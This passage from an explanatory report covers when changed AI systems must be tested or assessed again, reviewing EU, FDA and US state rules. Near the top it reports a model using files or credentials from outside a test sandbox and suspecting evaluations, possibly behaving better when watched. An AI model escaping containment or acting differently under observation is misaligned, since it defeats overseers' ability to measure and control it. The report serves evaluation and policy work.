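| **Old version** | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| **New version** | 15% | 80% | 3% |

More test runs would only measure the 3% more precisely. The August Risk Report lists this problem among its limitations, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

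Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how difficult such testing can be. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a separate government test, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

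In the worst case, the low score would mean very little. If Mythos 5.2 had also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, and always behaved well in those, the measured rate of 3.1% would correspond to a rate of about 78% in the rest. Both assumptions are extreme, since the 96% comes from a different test and a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing what it does.

There is also weak evidence that the improvement is real. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same sandbox tests, although it mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Mythos 5.2 did. A low score therefore doesn't seem to require unusual suspicion. The evidence is weak because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

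Developers can look separately at the runs in which neither version voiced suspicion. This helps, but those runs may be atypical because they may involve easier or less tempting situations. Replaying real work, as OpenAI does with its Codex records, should make a test harder to recognize. Developers can also compare test results with the model's behavior in monitored internal use. If a new version breaks fewer rules in tests but just as many in ordinary work, the better test score is probably misleading.

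## When do laws and regulators require a changed system to be assessed again?

Some laws also require certain products to be assessed again after a change, and a company can't drop that duty by revising its own policy. These laws probably don't cover the online shop's support assistant, because it isn't a medical device, the shop doesn't train frontier models, and customer service isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, though ranking job applicants is.

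### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must complete a conformity assessment before selling them. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. High-risk systems include those for listed purposes in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and those that are safety components of some regulated products.

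A later change can make a new conformity assessment necessary if it is a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change has to meet two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

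The law then treats the changed system as a new one, and whoever made the change becomes its provider. A retailer that alters a hiring tool could therefore take over duties from the company that sold it.

The new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. The Act takes its concept from older EU product law, whose official guide, the Blue Guide, lets a company skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. For an AI product, skipping tests requires the kind of change-impact analysis described earlier, though a new model or prompt could affect almost everything.

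In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff then use the tool to judge employees for promotion, give it attendance records and add a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, because the tool has a new purpose, new data and new functions. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
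- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly.

Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank, in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in a narrow definition, but the ambiguity the paper describes does exist.

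### Changes planned in advance

The Act explicitly exempts some changes to systems that keep learning after release. Such a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, covered it in the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned, which could help a provider whose system doesn't learn by itself.

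Suppose a vendor plans to retrain its hiring tool every three months. In the first assessment, the vendor specifies the kind of data it will use, the lowest acceptable accuracy and the largest acceptable difference in error rates between men and women. A retrained version that stays within those limits shouldn't need a new assessment. If a version falls outside them, the vendor can discard it or have it assessed again.

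It is less clear whether the vendor could plan in the same way to install the next version of a hosted model before that version exists. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broad definition would save work later. But a vendor can't credibly promise how an unknown model will behave. A promise to run particular tests and reject any model that fails them seems a better basis for an exemption.

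Even a well-planned change to one product can worsen the performance of another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor updates its system under a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second vendor validated its alarm on the old estimates, so the alarm may now work less well. Neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification, although the hospital's combined system has changed.

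### Dates and official guidance

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. In 2026 the European Union postponed them, and the new date depends on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from most of the rules until its design changes significantly. The original Act's introductory text treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

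This gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when an update would improve them. But a tool built on a hosted model can't stay the same forever, because the provider will eventually retire the model. A vendor that started selling its hiring tool in November 2027 might have to meet all the high-risk requirements when it replaces the model a year later, if regulators count the replacement as a significant change.

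The European Commission, the EU's executive body, plans to issue guidelines explaining what counts as a substantial modification. They are on a list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and Schnurr described them in June 2026 as still to come. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines the Commission published in May deal only with whether a system is high-risk.

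Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as in development.

Schnurr suggests that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and don't count, like those the EU already has for medical software. Another possible model is the draft guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under it, whether a software update counts depends partly on whether it creates new ways to attack the product. Examples like these would probably help more than another general definition.

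It isn't clear how the Act treats gradual rollouts. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions", and it sets rules for testing high-risk systems this way. An ordinary A/B test of an update might fall under those rules, or it might already count as putting the new version on the market.

### The EU code for the most advanced models

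The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with these rules.

Developers don't have to sign the code. Those that don't must show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support, while Meta had refused to sign. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

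Measure 1.2 of the code requires developers to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Developers choose the trigger points and must justify them. A trigger could be an amount of time or training compute, a new stage of development, wider access or a new tool. Bad results can lead to a broader or full assessment.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the serious risks, analyzes them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds protection if they aren't. The developer must do this before a model goes on the market and again if certain conditions arise later, but doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

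Measure 7.6 sets those later conditions. A developer has to reassess the model if it has good reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer said would invalidate its argument has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have materially changed, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power when it runs.
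- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

A developer can have a duty to reassess a model without ever retraining it. Giving an old model a web browser could create that duty, whereas Anthropic's own policy does not list new tools as a separate reason to reassess.

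If the developer changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the full assessment before making the changed model available on the market. The code gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, so assessing a change that needs new evaluations could take about a month. If the update has another cause, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report.

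The code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions. One exception is for a model whose abilities, tendencies and means of acting "have not changed". OpenAI's policy, described in the previous section, is looser because it requires no update if capabilities haven't *materially* changed. A model that has had a series of small improvements could therefore meet OpenAI's condition but not the code's.

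**Similarly safe models.** A developer can avoid some duties, including outside evaluations and the six-monthly update, by showing that a model is as safe as an earlier "reference" model. It has to meet three conditions for each risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on lighter tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin or a minor increase that doesn't materially add to the risk.
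3. No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially.

This is a sensible way to save work on a minor update, but supporting the second condition takes a large test. Suppose a developer wants to show that a score has risen by less than two points, and 10% of the answers flip. By the earlier calculation for the shop, the developer would need about 2,140 questions to have a 90% chance of succeeding when the true score hasn't changed. The code requires a safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify a sample size.

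A model released before the code was published can serve as the reference model without a full assessment under the code, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer reference model must have completed the full process. It isn't clear whether a model that skipped parts of the process because it counted as "similarly safe" can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could accumulate.

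The code covers models, not the products built on them, so a company that only builds a hiring tool on someone else's model ordinarily has no duties under it. But model developers must consider the software and computing power that a model will foreseeably be used with, and must test the model with tools and scaffolding like those it will have in use.

### Change plans for medical devices in the US

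The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more precise way to approve changes in advance. A company that wants to sell a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the agency finished its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the company intends to make.
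- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each change and release the update, including the results that each change must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

If the FDA authorizes the device with its plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the results meet the limits. The plan can't cover a change to the device's intended use. For any change outside the plan, the company has to decide under the FDA's ordinary rules whether it needs a new application. It does if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

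An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020. The software shows medical staff without specialist training how to move the probe when taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must state how large a change has to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must also give the measures, methods and acceptance limits for testing any change within its scope.

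In a hypothetical plan of this kind, the company may retrain the software to work with new probes. It must test each new version on 300 patients whose scans weren't used in training, and the share of usable images may be no more than three percentage points below the authorized version's. If the share is five points lower, the company can't release the update under the plan.

The FDA's approach also limits how much small losses can add up, because it uses fixed baselines rather than comparing each version with the last. The impact assessment compares the changed device with the version that has none of the planned changes, and covers how the changes might affect one another. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, the law also requires it to use the version of the existing device from before any changes under the plan.

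The disadvantage is that the company has to know in advance what it wants to change. This approach suits a device with one task and a clear measure of success. A plan for a general medical chatbot would be much harder to write, since it would need acceptance limits for a very wide range of questions.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic information, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

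SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers must follow their own published safety frameworks when they conduct these assessments. The law doesn't prescribe a set of tests to repeat after a modification.

The law also doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each company's rule is therefore public and the state can enforce it, but a company can still write a vague rule.

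New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, including the requirement for a report on a substantially modified model. A developer that already complies in California will probably have little extra to do when it updates a model.

### Three changes under each set of rules

Suppose four companies each replace a model, edit a system prompt or install a new safeguard classifier. One sells a hiring tool in the EU, another sells a medical device in the US, and the other two develop frontier models, one under the EU code and one under California's law.

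| Change | EU hiring tool | EU code | FDA change plan | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | Full assessment before release, possibly reusing earlier results | Allowed if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | New transparency report |
| Edited system prompt | Unclear, unless it changes the tool's purpose | Full assessment if it materially undermines the safety argument | Allowed if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | Unclear |
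| New safeguard classifier | Unclear, especially if it is an improvement | Full assessment if it materially undermines the safety argument | Allowed if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | Unclear |

Whether the EU rules require a new assessment depends largely on the change's effects, which the company can't know without testing. A vendor that replaces the model in its hiring tool, for instance, has to measure accuracy for different groups of applicants before it can tell whether the change affects compliance. It is also unclear what happens if the provider of a hosted model changes it without notice. The tool's behavior may have changed substantially, but the vendor didn't make the change and may not know about it.

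**The system prompt.** Schnurr suggests that guidance cover, among other topics, prompt edits "that unlock new capabilities". But an edit could do harm without adding capabilities. If a new line in the hiring tool's prompt favors applicants without career gaps, the tool may reject more parents who took time off. That could affect compliance, even though the model and the tool's purpose haven't changed.

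The EU code requires developers to include the system prompt in their reports to regulators, but it doesn't require a full assessment after every edit. Deleting a safety instruction might still undermine the argument that the system is safe. California's duty applies to modified versions of a model. A prompt isn't part of the trained model, so editing it probably doesn't trigger the duty unless the developer's own framework covers prompt edits.

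The wording leaves room for disagreement over whether replacing the hiring tool's safeguard classifier with a better one requires a new assessment. The Act's definition covers any unplanned change that affects compliance, which could include an improvement. Under the Blue Guide, the change must create a new hazard or raise the risk, so a better classifier wouldn't count. But a classifier can improve on average while missing more of one kind of harmful content, and the vendor would need separate results for each kind to rule that out.

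The EU code lists input and output filters as safety measures, and treats a model with different safeguards as a different version. Its examples of reasons for a full assessment don't include replacing a filter, but the general condition would cover a replacement that made the safeguards materially weaker. If the loss of protection is small, the developer has to judge whether the change is material, as it does under its own policy.
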